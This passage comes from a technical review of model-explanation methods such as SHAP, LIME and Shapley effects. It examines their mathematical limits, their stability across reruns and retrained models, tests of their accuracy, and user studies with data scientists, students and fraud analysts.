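| Total index | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) states that, in general, an input's Shapley effect lies between its main effect and its total effect. Of the three measures, only Shapley effects always add up to the output's full variance.

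SHAP applies the same rule to a single row of the ANOVA table. The first row gives each feature the familiar score of 3.75. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) explain that the scores are local when the value function uses the prediction for one case and global when it uses the variance.

Averaging SHAP scores over many people does not recover the Shapley effects, though. In the two-yes model, a feature's SHAP score is 3.75 or −3.75 for half of the people and 1.25 or −1.25 for the other half. The average square is about 7.8, less than the Shapley effect of 9.375. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features before the scores are squared, so each feature gets a quarter of the interaction's variance instead of half. Rankings based on average SHAP scores can therefore understate features that matter mainly in combination.

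None of these measures depends on whether the model is right, and a feature can have a large effect on the output while making the predictions worse. Fumagalli and colleagues define a separate value function based on how much a set of features improves the accuracy of the predictions.

Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects especially when inputs depend on each other. An older extension of ANOVA to dependent inputs can give an input negative importance, and it doesn't work when some combinations of inputs never occur. Shapley effects avoid both problems, but they make it harder to tell which inputs the program uses. One of Owen and Prieur's examples is the function 1,000,000x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. Nearly all of the output comes from x₁, but the two inputs have equal Shapley effects because knowing either is enough to work out the output. Equal scores make sense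 for deciding which quantity to measure, but they could mislead someone trying to find out what the code does, much as observational SHAP scores can mislead an auditor.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns that these measures also cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. In the two-yes model, each feature has a Shapley effect of one half because the features interact. If a model returns x₁ and the data contain an exact copy, x₂, each feature also has a Shapley effect of one half, even though the model uses only x₁.

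### Programs that compute the same function

SHAP and LIME rely on how a model's outputs respond to changed inputs, which is the same kind of evidence that robustness tests use. Schuster and Boge (2025) warn in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that explanations drawn from outputs rather than internal computations may not capture a model's true reasoning.

Of the two lenders described earlier, one uses a program that divides debt by income and the other uses a program with a lookup table. Suppose applicants earn either £20,000 or £40,000 and owe either £5,000 or £10,000, with all four combinations equally common. The first program refuses anyone whose debt is more than a quarter of their income, and the four-row table gives the same answers. Both refuse only the applicants who earn £20,000 and owe £10,000. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, income and debt each have a SHAP score of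 −0.375 for a refused applicant under either program. LIME also gives the same scores for both programs if it uses the same altered copies and settings.

Some researchers think attributions should depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) formally requires *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get equal attributions. A method that violates this requirement may be sensitive to unimportant details of the network's implementation, which is a good reason to want invariance when studying how inputs affect the output. However, no method that satisfies the requirement can distinguish between two equivalent networks.

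In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two small networks, one in which signals travel in loops and one in which they pass along a chain. They prove that, given any input, both networks produce each output with exactly the same probability after a certain delay. An experimenter who sets only the inputs and reads only the outputs at that delay therefore gets no evidence about which network is which, however many trials they run.

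The same-function argument does not hold for path-dependent TreeSHAP, TreeSHAP's original mode, because reordering a tree's splits can change the scores without changing the predictions. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues built two equivalent trees for which the method ranks different features as most important on a non-negligible share of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which a feature's score has opposite signs in two equivalent trees.

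Scores computed by reading a tree's structure still do not describe its reasoning, because nobody could work out the order of the tree's questions from a handful of scores. Anyone who has the tree can follow an applicant's path through it directly. Filom and colleagues regard the scores' dependence on the tree's structure as a defect.

The same-function argument is sound, but the scores measure something weaker than robustness. Sobol' indices and SHAP scores are averages, and a model with low average sensitivity can still have a serious weakness. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.20 to the output of anyone whose income ends in 137. If one applicant in 1,000 has such an income, and outputs typically differ from the average by about 0.20, this rule accounts for only 0.1% of the variance. But anyone who knew about it could gain the extra 0.20 by misstating their income by £500 or less. Owen describes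 the total index as the most "damage" an adversary controlling an input could do, but measures damage by variance, not by the worst single result. A SHAP score is even less informative about small changes, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it need not show whether the output would rise or fall.

### What changing an input can establish

Changing an input is still a causal experiment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a philosophical tradition, *interventionism*, in which causal explanation is mainly about manipulation, control and what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, if someone enters a larger debt in the form and the output falls, the debt entered is a cause of the output. The experiment is also unusually well controlled, because the experimenter can hold every other input fixed.

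Changing a model's inputs can refute some claims about its reasons. If a lender says that its model ignores postcodes, two applications that differ only in postcode but get different outputs prove the lender wrong. A nonzero interventional SHAP score for postcode, if calculated exactly, would also refute the claim, but a score of zero would not prove that the model ignores postcodes.

Claims like "we refused you because of your debt" are harder to refute, because the applicant's income might also have been low enough to cause a refusal by itself. An experimenter would need to raise the income and then vary the debt.

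Some of the altered inputs are also unlike any real case, such as the earlier applications whose debt-to-income ratio doesn't match the debt and income. If a program returned 0 for every such mismatch, most of the copies that SHAP makes by mixing entries from different people would trigger this check. The scores would then largely describe a check that never affects a genuine application. They would be correct about the program's outputs but would do little to explain why it refused a real person.

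A lookup table covering every 20-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need about 10⁹⁴ rows, so a real language model that handles such texts must do something more economical. This shows that the model generalises, but it doesn't show how, since even two short programs can multiply numbers by different methods and always give the same answers.

Well-chosen changes to the inputs can at least reveal which features work together. Fel and colleagues adapted Sobol' indices to single photographs by randomly fading regions and recording the network's outputs. They then compared each region's first-order and total indices. For a photograph of a lynx, they concluded that the tips of its ears mattered only when an eye was visible. A single SHAP or LIME score for the ears would not show that condition.

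Whether anyone needs more than this depends on the question. Schuster and Boge argue that different explanations suit different purposes, and that someone debugging a model needs more faithful detail than a user deciding whether to trust a prediction. Which program the lender uses makes no practical difference to an applicant whose inputs both lenders' programs cover.

The difference matters when somebody earns £60,000 and owes £20,000. The program that computes the ratio will reject this person because the debt is a third of the income. The table has no matching row, so its result depends on how its programmer chose to handle missing rows. Someone could predict the outcome from a description of the program, but not from tests on the original four kinds of applicant. The case for looking beyond behaviour is therefore strongest when people will use a model on untested inputs.

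### Networks trained on a known rule

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, tested whether SHAP and LIME could detect that a network had learned the wrong rule. They used an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
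- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse was an out-patient

The data contained the 12 features needed to apply the rule and 52 irrelevant ones. In the "type A" training sets, ineligible applicants often failed several conditions at once, so a network could classify nearly 99% of similar cases correctly using only four of the six conditions. In the "type B" sets, each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, so all six were needed to classify every case correctly.

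The researchers also built tests in which applicants met every condition except possibly one. A network could do well on these only if it had learned that condition. The table shows the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Ordinary type A test | Age and gender test | Patient and distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
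| 2,400 type B cases | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 type B cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Steging and colleagues then averaged SHAP scores over 500 test cases and examined ten LIME explanations for each combination of network and training data. The SHAP scores revealed the problem with the network trained on 2,400 type A cases. Gender and patient type were missing from the 20 highest-scoring features, and distance scored about the same as the irrelevant features.

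The network trained on 50,000 type A cases got only 64.4% of the special test right, when random guessing would get 50%. Yet SHAP gave high scores to patient type and distance, so someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the network had learned the condition. LIME's explanations did not contradict SHAP's. Steging and colleagues conclude that the methods can expose an unsound rule but cannot guarantee that a rule is sound.

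A chart of average absolute SHAP scores can look identical for a correct model and one that is always wrong. Suppose half of patients are in-patients, half of spouses live nearby, and the two are independent. The correct rule accepts in-patients' spouses who live nearby and out-patients' spouses who live far away. A network that had learned the opposite rule would be wrong about every applicant. Under both rules, each feature's SHAP score is 0.25 or −0.25 for every applicant, so its average absolute score is 0.25.

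Low scores can be hard to interpret too. Gender affects eligibility only for people between 60 and 64, so it would have a low average score even in a network that had learned the rule perfectly. The network's scores should therefore be compared with those SHAP would give the correct rule. A mismatch would be evidence of an error, but the network could still be wrong if the scores matched, as the reversed rule shows.

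The special tests that identified the bad networks also relied only on choosing inputs and checking outputs. The study therefore suggests that one average score per feature omits too much, but it is poor evidence that only an internal examination can reveal a wrong rule. The researchers could design a test for each condition because they knew the correct rule. A lender looking for an unknown flaw would first have to guess what it might be.

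### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can experiment on those as well as on its inputs. For the two small networks that He and colleagues built, recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

He and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 *attention heads*, components that move information between words. The task was to complete sentences such as "Alice and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Alice". The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that carried the answer, using a procedure called an *interchange intervention*:

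1. Run the model on one sentence.
2. Run it on a second sentence with a different answer, and record what the chosen heads produce.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace those heads' activity with the recording.
4. Check whether the model now gives the second sentence's answer.

They measured how often this succeeded on 2,048 pairs of sentences, for every subset of the 14 most influential heads. They repeated the test on five models that shared the same design and training recipe and differed from each other only in their random starting points. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, while each of the others needed two.

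This evidence shows which parts of the network carry the answer, which SHAP and LIME cannot do. However, the six models had similar accuracy on only one task, which does not establish that they compute the same function. They might behave differently on other sentences, in which case tests on inputs could tell them apart.

Internal evidence has some of the same problems as SHAP and LIME. The number of heads needed depends on the success rate required of the intervention, much as a LIME score depends on the kernel width. With a stricter threshold of 95%, some of the five similar models needed two heads and others three, and one model's count went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. Replacing the activity of a few heads can also put a network into a state that no real sentence would produce, just as mixing two applicants' entries can produce an impossible application.

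Finding the heads that carry an answer also does not explain how they compute it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result by Méloux and others that one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits. A researcher could instead record every calculation the network performs on an input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this record is always available and formally proves what the output is, but is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

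Partial access to a model's internals can also leave important questions open. In one experiment, He and colleagues tried to measure how far a four-unit network works as a whole rather than as separate parts, using a scale with a maximum of 1.21 bits. With one unit unrecorded, networks with values anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits produced identical data. An applicant or outside auditor usually cannot record any of the units in a lender's model, but if the lender lets them run it, they can submit pairs of applications designed to distinguish between the rules the lender might be using.

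## Tests of accuracy and repeatability

To test whether an explanation is accurate, researchers need to know how the model reached its prediction, and for a black box they usually don't. They can instead use synthetic data with known relationships or explain a model simple enough to read directly. Repeatability is easier to test because researchers only need to run the method again on the same input, a similar input or a retrained model.

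### Data with known coefficients

Cickovic and Serafino reported a simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 features and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, though most correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20.

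Cickovic and Serafino fitted four models to each dataset: a linear regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree ensemble. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the rankings with the weights they had used to generate the data. They repeated the procedure 500 times and reported the agreement for the top ten features.

Their measure of agreement, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With ten features, swapping the first and sixth in one ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.70, and swapping the first and tenth lowers it to 0.02.

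Agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, at least one of the three features with the largest weights fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight rose into the top ranks.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But they compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with the fitted models. Suppose the true repayment score is 3 × income + 1 × savings, where the two features are on the same scale and almost always equal. A model that computed 1 × income + 3 × savings would make nearly the same predictions. An accurate explanation of that model would rank savings first, but their test would count that as a mistake.

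The fall in agreement could therefore come from the models, the explanation methods or both. Anyone can read the linear regressions' fitted weights, so comparing each explanation with those weights would show how much error the explanation method had added. Cickovic and Serafino do not report that comparison.

Their results are more directly relevant to people who use SHAP or LIME to find out what actually makes borrowers repay. Even when the real process was a simple weighted sum, a single run could be badly misleading about it. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features and reporting one score per group. This would help in the savings example, since both formulas give the pair a total weight of 4. They acknowledge that when many features are correlated, defining sensible groups can be a research project in itself.

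### Models simple enough to read

Other researchers have compared explanations with the models themselves. One experiment used 14 public datasets and 35 readable models (decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers). The researchers averaged five explanations of each prediction and compared the top features with those the model relied on most. The features that SHAP and LIME scored highest were usually relevant, but both methods missed many other relevant features, and their full rankings matched the models' own rankings moderately well at best.

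The scoring method accounts for some of the missed features. For a decision tree, the researchers counted every feature on the path to the prediction as relevant, but they counted a feature as part of the explanation only if its score was in the top 5% of the range of scores. If the path tests five features and one scores far above the others, the explanation counts as finding only one of them, even if the other four rank next.

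SHAP's top features were almost always relevant for decision trees, but much less often for linear and logistic regressions. For the regressions, the researchers treated the features with the largest coefficients as the correct top features for every person. But SHAP gives an applicant with exactly average debt a debt score of zero, and the test counts this as an error if debt has the largest coefficient. The researchers acknowledged that SHAP scores are not defined to measure importance in this sense.

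LIME did worst on naive Bayes models, where the relationship between a feature and the output was often too curved for its linear surrogate to approximate. It did best on linear regressions, and it found exactly the right features for three datasets made up mostly or entirely of categorical data. This is what we would expect from LIME's mathematics, but it also means that success on a readable model is weak evidence of success on a complicated one.

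### Deleting the top features

When researchers can't read a model, they often test an explanation by altering the features it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes more than it does for randomly chosen features. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, did this with six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will travel by air rather than by truck or ship. Setting SHAP's top five features to their average values changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.3 points for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features.

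Most of the 47 features were yes/no indicators, such as whether a shipment was going to Nigeria, and an average such as 13% does not match any actual shipment. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features.

This is good evidence that both methods pick out features the models use. But a random choice is easy to beat, because 38 of the features are destination countries, and many of them received very few shipments. The test also concerns the features' average importance, so SHAP or LIME could do well on it and still explain a particular shipment poorly.

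In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out that a tester can guarantee a perfect score for SHAP or for LIME by altering the inputs the same way the method does. They also criticise tests that compare explanations with a linear model's coefficients. For example, a test that checks only the order and signs of the features cannot distinguish a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 from one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3.

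One proposed test checks whether an explanation's top features are enough to predict the model's output. For a refused applicant, this means finding the people who are most similar on those features alone and checking whether the model refused them too. The test uses only real cases, so it avoids the problem of impossible inputs. However, some explanations that an auditor should reject would also pass. If one feature is an exact copy of another, it predicts the output equally well even if the model never uses it.

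Rawal and colleagues also warn that a model's owner can make SHAP and LIME report harmless features while the model relies on a protected characteristic such as race.

### Running the same explanation twice

LIME draws new altered copies of the input every time it runs, so its explanation of the same prediction can change. *S-LIME* (2021) demonstrates this with an ensemble of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. The researchers explained one prediction 100 times, asking for five features each time, and LIME selected only three features consistently. The number of copies needed for stable results is hard to know in advance. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes measuring how much repeated explanations of the same prediction agree.

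KernelSHAP also relies on random sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it five times for each person, using the same model but a different random sample of 100 background rows each time. SHAP's official tutorials commonly use 100 rows. In one example, a model confidently predicted that a loan applicant was a bad risk. The top three features were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

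Most results were less dramatic. For one type of neural network, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96–97% of runs on two small datasets, but in only 70% of runs on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. On that larger dataset, two runs had different top features 43% of the time.

The scores changed little between runs, but small changes can reverse a ranking when scores are close. If two features have true scores of 0.051 and 0.049, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.003, about a third of runs will put them in the wrong order. It would be more accurate to report that the two features matter about equally. On the dataset of 45,000 borrowers, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than explanations of borderline ones, so users cannot assume that a confident prediction will have a stable explanation.

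More computation can reduce this kind of instability. Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which SHAP became more stable as the background sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. Even with 100 rows, though, explaining 9,000 predictions once took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. TreeSHAP avoids the problem for tree ensembles because it doesn't sample sets of features.

An approach that needs less computation is to replace the random background rows with the centres of clusters found by an algorithm called *K-means*. Repeated runs then agree much more closely. Hwang and colleagues compared both methods with scores based on all of the training data. For a decision tree trained on the 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons using K-means, but in only 6% using random rows.

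Runs that use k-means give nearly the same scores each time, but k-means changes the baseline, so the scores measure something slightly different. Stability tests can detect only random error, so they miss this and any other error that repeats on every run. For example, an exact SHAP calculation that relies heavily on impossible applications will produce the same scores each time.

### Slightly different inputs

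Two applicants who earn £30,000 and £30,100 should usually get similar explanations. One way to measure this is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used such a measure on images and found LIME and SHAP much less stable than gradient-based methods. Vascotto and colleagues considered the instability so well established that they left both methods out of their own experiments.

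*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model fixed but rounded its continuous inputs into bins. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in some conditions the SHAP scores changed greatly in up to 94% of cases while the class stayed the same. The sizes of the scores changed more than their order, so the most important feature usually stayed the same.

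These figures may make SHAP look worse than it is, because the predicted class can stay the same while the predicted probability changes. If rounding moves the probability from 0.40 to 0.30, the lender refuses the applicant either way, but the SHAP scores have to change because they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A fairer test would compare the change in the scores with the change in the probability.

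LIME's scores also changed, but with five or more bins, the change was no larger than the difference between two runs on the same input. LIME may have been insensitive to the rounding, or its randomness may have hidden the effect.

### Retrained models

Suppose income and savings are closely correlated and predict repayment equally well. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next a model that relies mostly on savings. Because the most important feature differs between the two models, an explanation method that ranks the features the same way for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

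In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this argument into a theorem that no method can simultaneously rank every pair of features, describe each model correctly and give the same ranking after retraining. They stress that this is not a fault in SHAP, which calculates the correct scores for each model. A method can avoid this conflict by declaring a tie between features.

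They also trained 20 tree ensembles with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if SHAP reversed the order of any pair of correlated features in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable.

Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey doesn't support this, because one reversal near the bottom of a ranking was enough to make a dataset count as unstable. They also call 68% a conservative estimate, although datasets with many pairs of features have many chances to cross the threshold by luck. A pair that truly reverses in only 5% of models has about an 8% chance of reversing in more than 10% of a sample of 20 models. With 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one will do so is about 90% if the pairs are independent.

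There are other reasons for caution. The three authors are independent researchers, and the paper appears to be an unreviewed preprint. It also misstates a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what users can infer from methods that have them.

Hwang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, varying the random seed for training separately from the one for the explanation. On datasets of 392 and 988 people, retraining the model usually changed the SHAP scores more than rerunning SHAP did, but on two datasets of about 45,000 people, rerunning SHAP changed them more. An analyst with a small dataset may therefore gain little from a more precise SHAP calculation if another seed would have produced a different model.

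Balfaqih and Arief retrained their freight models 20 times on different random portions of the data and compared the top five features between each pair of runs. They scored each pair by dividing the number of features the two lists shared by the number that appeared in either list. Lists that share four features score 0.67, and lists that share three score 0.43. The average scores were 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree ensembles and 0.38 for a baseline neural network.

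Explanations also differed between types of model. The models' average accuracies were within four percentage points of each other, but the average overlap between their top five features was only 0.44. The linear model and the smaller neural networks relied more on the destination country and the type of product, while the largest neural network and the tree ensembles relied more on quantity, price and weight. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that make the same predictions. Each explanation may describe its own model accurately, but a logistics manager who saw only one could mistake it for a fact about freight.

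Some rankings are more stable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from models retrained on elite football data had an average correlation of 0.990 for random forests, a type of tree ensemble, and 0.909 for neural networks. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in data from the lender Lending Club, even though age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. The models relied on age about three times as much as on length of credit history, so retraining never reversed their order. Correlated features therefore make a ranking unstable only if they are also similarly important.

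Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 models when rankings are unstable. In their synthetic data, this reduced reversals within correlated groups to below 1%. It worked less well for two measurements in breast cancer data with a correlation of 0.98, whose order reversed 45% of the time with single models and 30% of the time with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so they may have been comparing the same average with itself.

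Averaged scores also describe what the training process tends to produce, while the refused applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision. The lender could solve this by basing decisions on the average output of all 25 models. Because Shapley values are additive, the average of an applicant's 25 sets of SHAP scores would then be the exact scores for the combined model, provided all 25 sets used the same baseline.

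Whether this is worth doing depends partly on which features swap ranks. In a simulated lending experiment by Caraker and colleagues, the top reason given for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants depended on which of 25 models was used. Five of the eight features were correlated kinds of income, and the most common swap was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might reasonably regard as the same reason.

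### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) measures how often different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Its measures include the share of top features that two explanations have in common, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that also have the same rank. Suppose LIME's top three features for the refused applicant are income, debt and postcode, all negative, while SHAP's are debt (negative), income (positive) and age (negative). The explanations share two of three features, but only debt has the same sign in both, and neither shared feature has the same rank.

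*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises results for six methods and four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted a patient had diabetes. SHAP gave the patient's body mass index of 31.3 a negative score, counting it as evidence against diabetes, while LIME gave it a positive score. Both could be right, for example if a higher index raises the predicted risk but this patient's index is slightly below the baseline average.

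*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between two methods is evidence about the quality of their explanations only if they use the same value function, baseline and way of altering inputs. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing their value functions. These checks will often explain why the methods disagree, but the user still has to decide which quantity they wanted.

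Agreement among methods can also mislead, because similar methods can easily make the same mistake. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, and treats agreement among them as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both based on Shapley's formula, and KernelSHAP and LIME both fit linear regressions to altered inputs.

Schuster and Boge think agreement between methods should count only if each method gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. They cite research on heat maps that highlight the important parts of an image, which found that several kinds of heat map looked strikingly similar whether the network had been trained or still had random weights. Such heat maps are stable and may agree with one another, but they reveal little about what a network has learned. Schuster and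 Boge acknowledge that even methods that meet both conditions could be wrong.

Vascotto and colleagues respond to disagreement between methods by combining the feature rankings from several methods designed for neural networks. Combining explanations makes sense if each is a noisy estimate of the same quantity, because some of the errors will cancel out. It makes less sense when the methods use different comparisons. The refused applicant's income, for instance, scored −0.12, −0.10 or +0.30 depending on the comparison. The average, about +0.03, does not measure income's contribution under any of the three comparisons.

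## Studies of people using the scores, and their use in lending and medicine

People can misread an accurate score, and even those who read it correctly may not make better decisions. Researchers have tested this on data scientists, students and fraud analysts, using different measures. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a model or its explanation, others count how often people follow the model, and a few check whether people's decisions improve.

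Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of patients correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 70%. An explanation that persuades the doctor to follow the model every time raises accuracy to 80%, but so would telling the doctor to copy the model. To do better than 80%, the doctor has to recognise some of the model's mistakes. An explanation that only makes the model more convincing could lead the doctor to accept mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

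Researchers often define good reliance as agreeing with a model when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Jessica, who writes for the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that this definition counts some sensible choices as errors. If a model misdiagnoses one patient in five and a doctor cannot tell which diagnoses are wrong, the doctor's best policy is to follow all of them. Under this definition, the doctor would still have relied too much on the model for every misdiagnosed patient.

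### Data scientists reading SHAP charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists could use explanations to notice problems in a dataset and a model. They trained models on 1994 American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and planted several problems. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as someone might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38.

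Eleven employees of a large technology company explored the data. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which people can read directly. On average they noticed 2.5 of six issues. Four questioned the jump at 38, and only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names.

Participants were still fairly confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the jump in the additive model and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran tests on the data, found that the results for age matched SHAP's, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the tests used the same altered ages as the model, so the results would have matched whether or not the ages were right.

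Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw genuine charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the content. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as everyone else did. Across all the groups, roughly two thirds of participants rated its readiness highly.

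Few participants could explain what the charts measured, even though everyone had access to a tutorial. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% accurately described the axis that showed the scores, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. These figures combine people using SHAP and people using the additive model, but the SHAP users made more mistakes reading the charts and reported more mental effort.

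Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists "over-trust and misuse" the tools. Their evidence of misreading is strong, but their evidence that the charts increased trust is weaker, because no group judged the model without the charts. Some participants said they would deploy the model because its performance figures looked good, and they might have said the same without the charts. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

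### Predicting what a model will do

If an explanation helps people understand a model, they should get better at predicting its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME and four other methods this way, but not SHAP. The 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000.

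In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, students saw an input and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output after a specified edit to the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so students could not do well by guessing the true answer.

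LIME raised accuracy on the census data from about 71% by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). On film reviews, the gain was 1 point (interval about −9 to 11).

The census result is encouraging but not conclusive. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons, one for each method on each dataset, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.014). If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because the students answered the same questions twice and no group repeated them without explanations. But practice alone probably did not help much, since several of the other methods produced almost no improvement.

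One film review shows how LIME can fail at this task. The network classified the review as positive. LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, on top of a starting value of 0.91. The researchers then replaced three of the five words, changing "human events" to "devoid events", for example. According to LIME's weights, losing all three words would lower the output by less than 0.12, so a student would reasonably expect the classification to stay positive. The network classified the edited review as negative. LIME had estimated the effect of deleting the original words, not of replacing them with negative ones.

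The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. They gave LIME the highest average rating on both datasets, including the reviews, where it had barely helped them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations led to more correct answers. They could not rule out a small relationship, because the estimated change in accuracy for each extra rating point on the reviews ranged from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. Still, anyone who chooses an explanation method by asking users which they prefer could easily choose one that doesn't help.

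### Fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, studied three professional fraud analysts doing something close to their normal work, rather than students doing the artificial task of predicting a network's outputs. An online retailer used a tree ensemble to score orders for fraud risk, and the analysts decided whether to accept the orders the model was uncertain about.

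The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then the model's score as well, and finally the score with an explanation listing six features. Their accuracy was 62.0% with the order details alone and fell to 51.0% with the score added. When an explanation accompanied the score, accuracy was 59.7% with SHAP and 58.6% with LIME. The analysts took about 60 seconds per order with the details alone, 45 with the score, 46 with SHAP and 50 with LIME.

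Explanations therefore appeared to recover most of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. But Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any explanation and the score alone, even at a lenient threshold of 10%. Half of the orders in the sample were also fraudulent, which is unrealistic, so analysts who expected the usual amount of fraud might have approved too many orders.

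Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts. They made it more realistic by using the actual fraud rate among such orders, 15%, and letting analysts pass suspicious orders to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. Each condition included 500 orders.

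They measured lost revenue as well as accuracy. In their main analysis, approving a fraudulent order cost three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a fee and may attract more fraud. Rejecting a genuine order cost 0.8 times its value, because some customers would pay another way and most would come back. A missed fraud therefore cost nearly four times as much as a wrongly rejected order of the same value.

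| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
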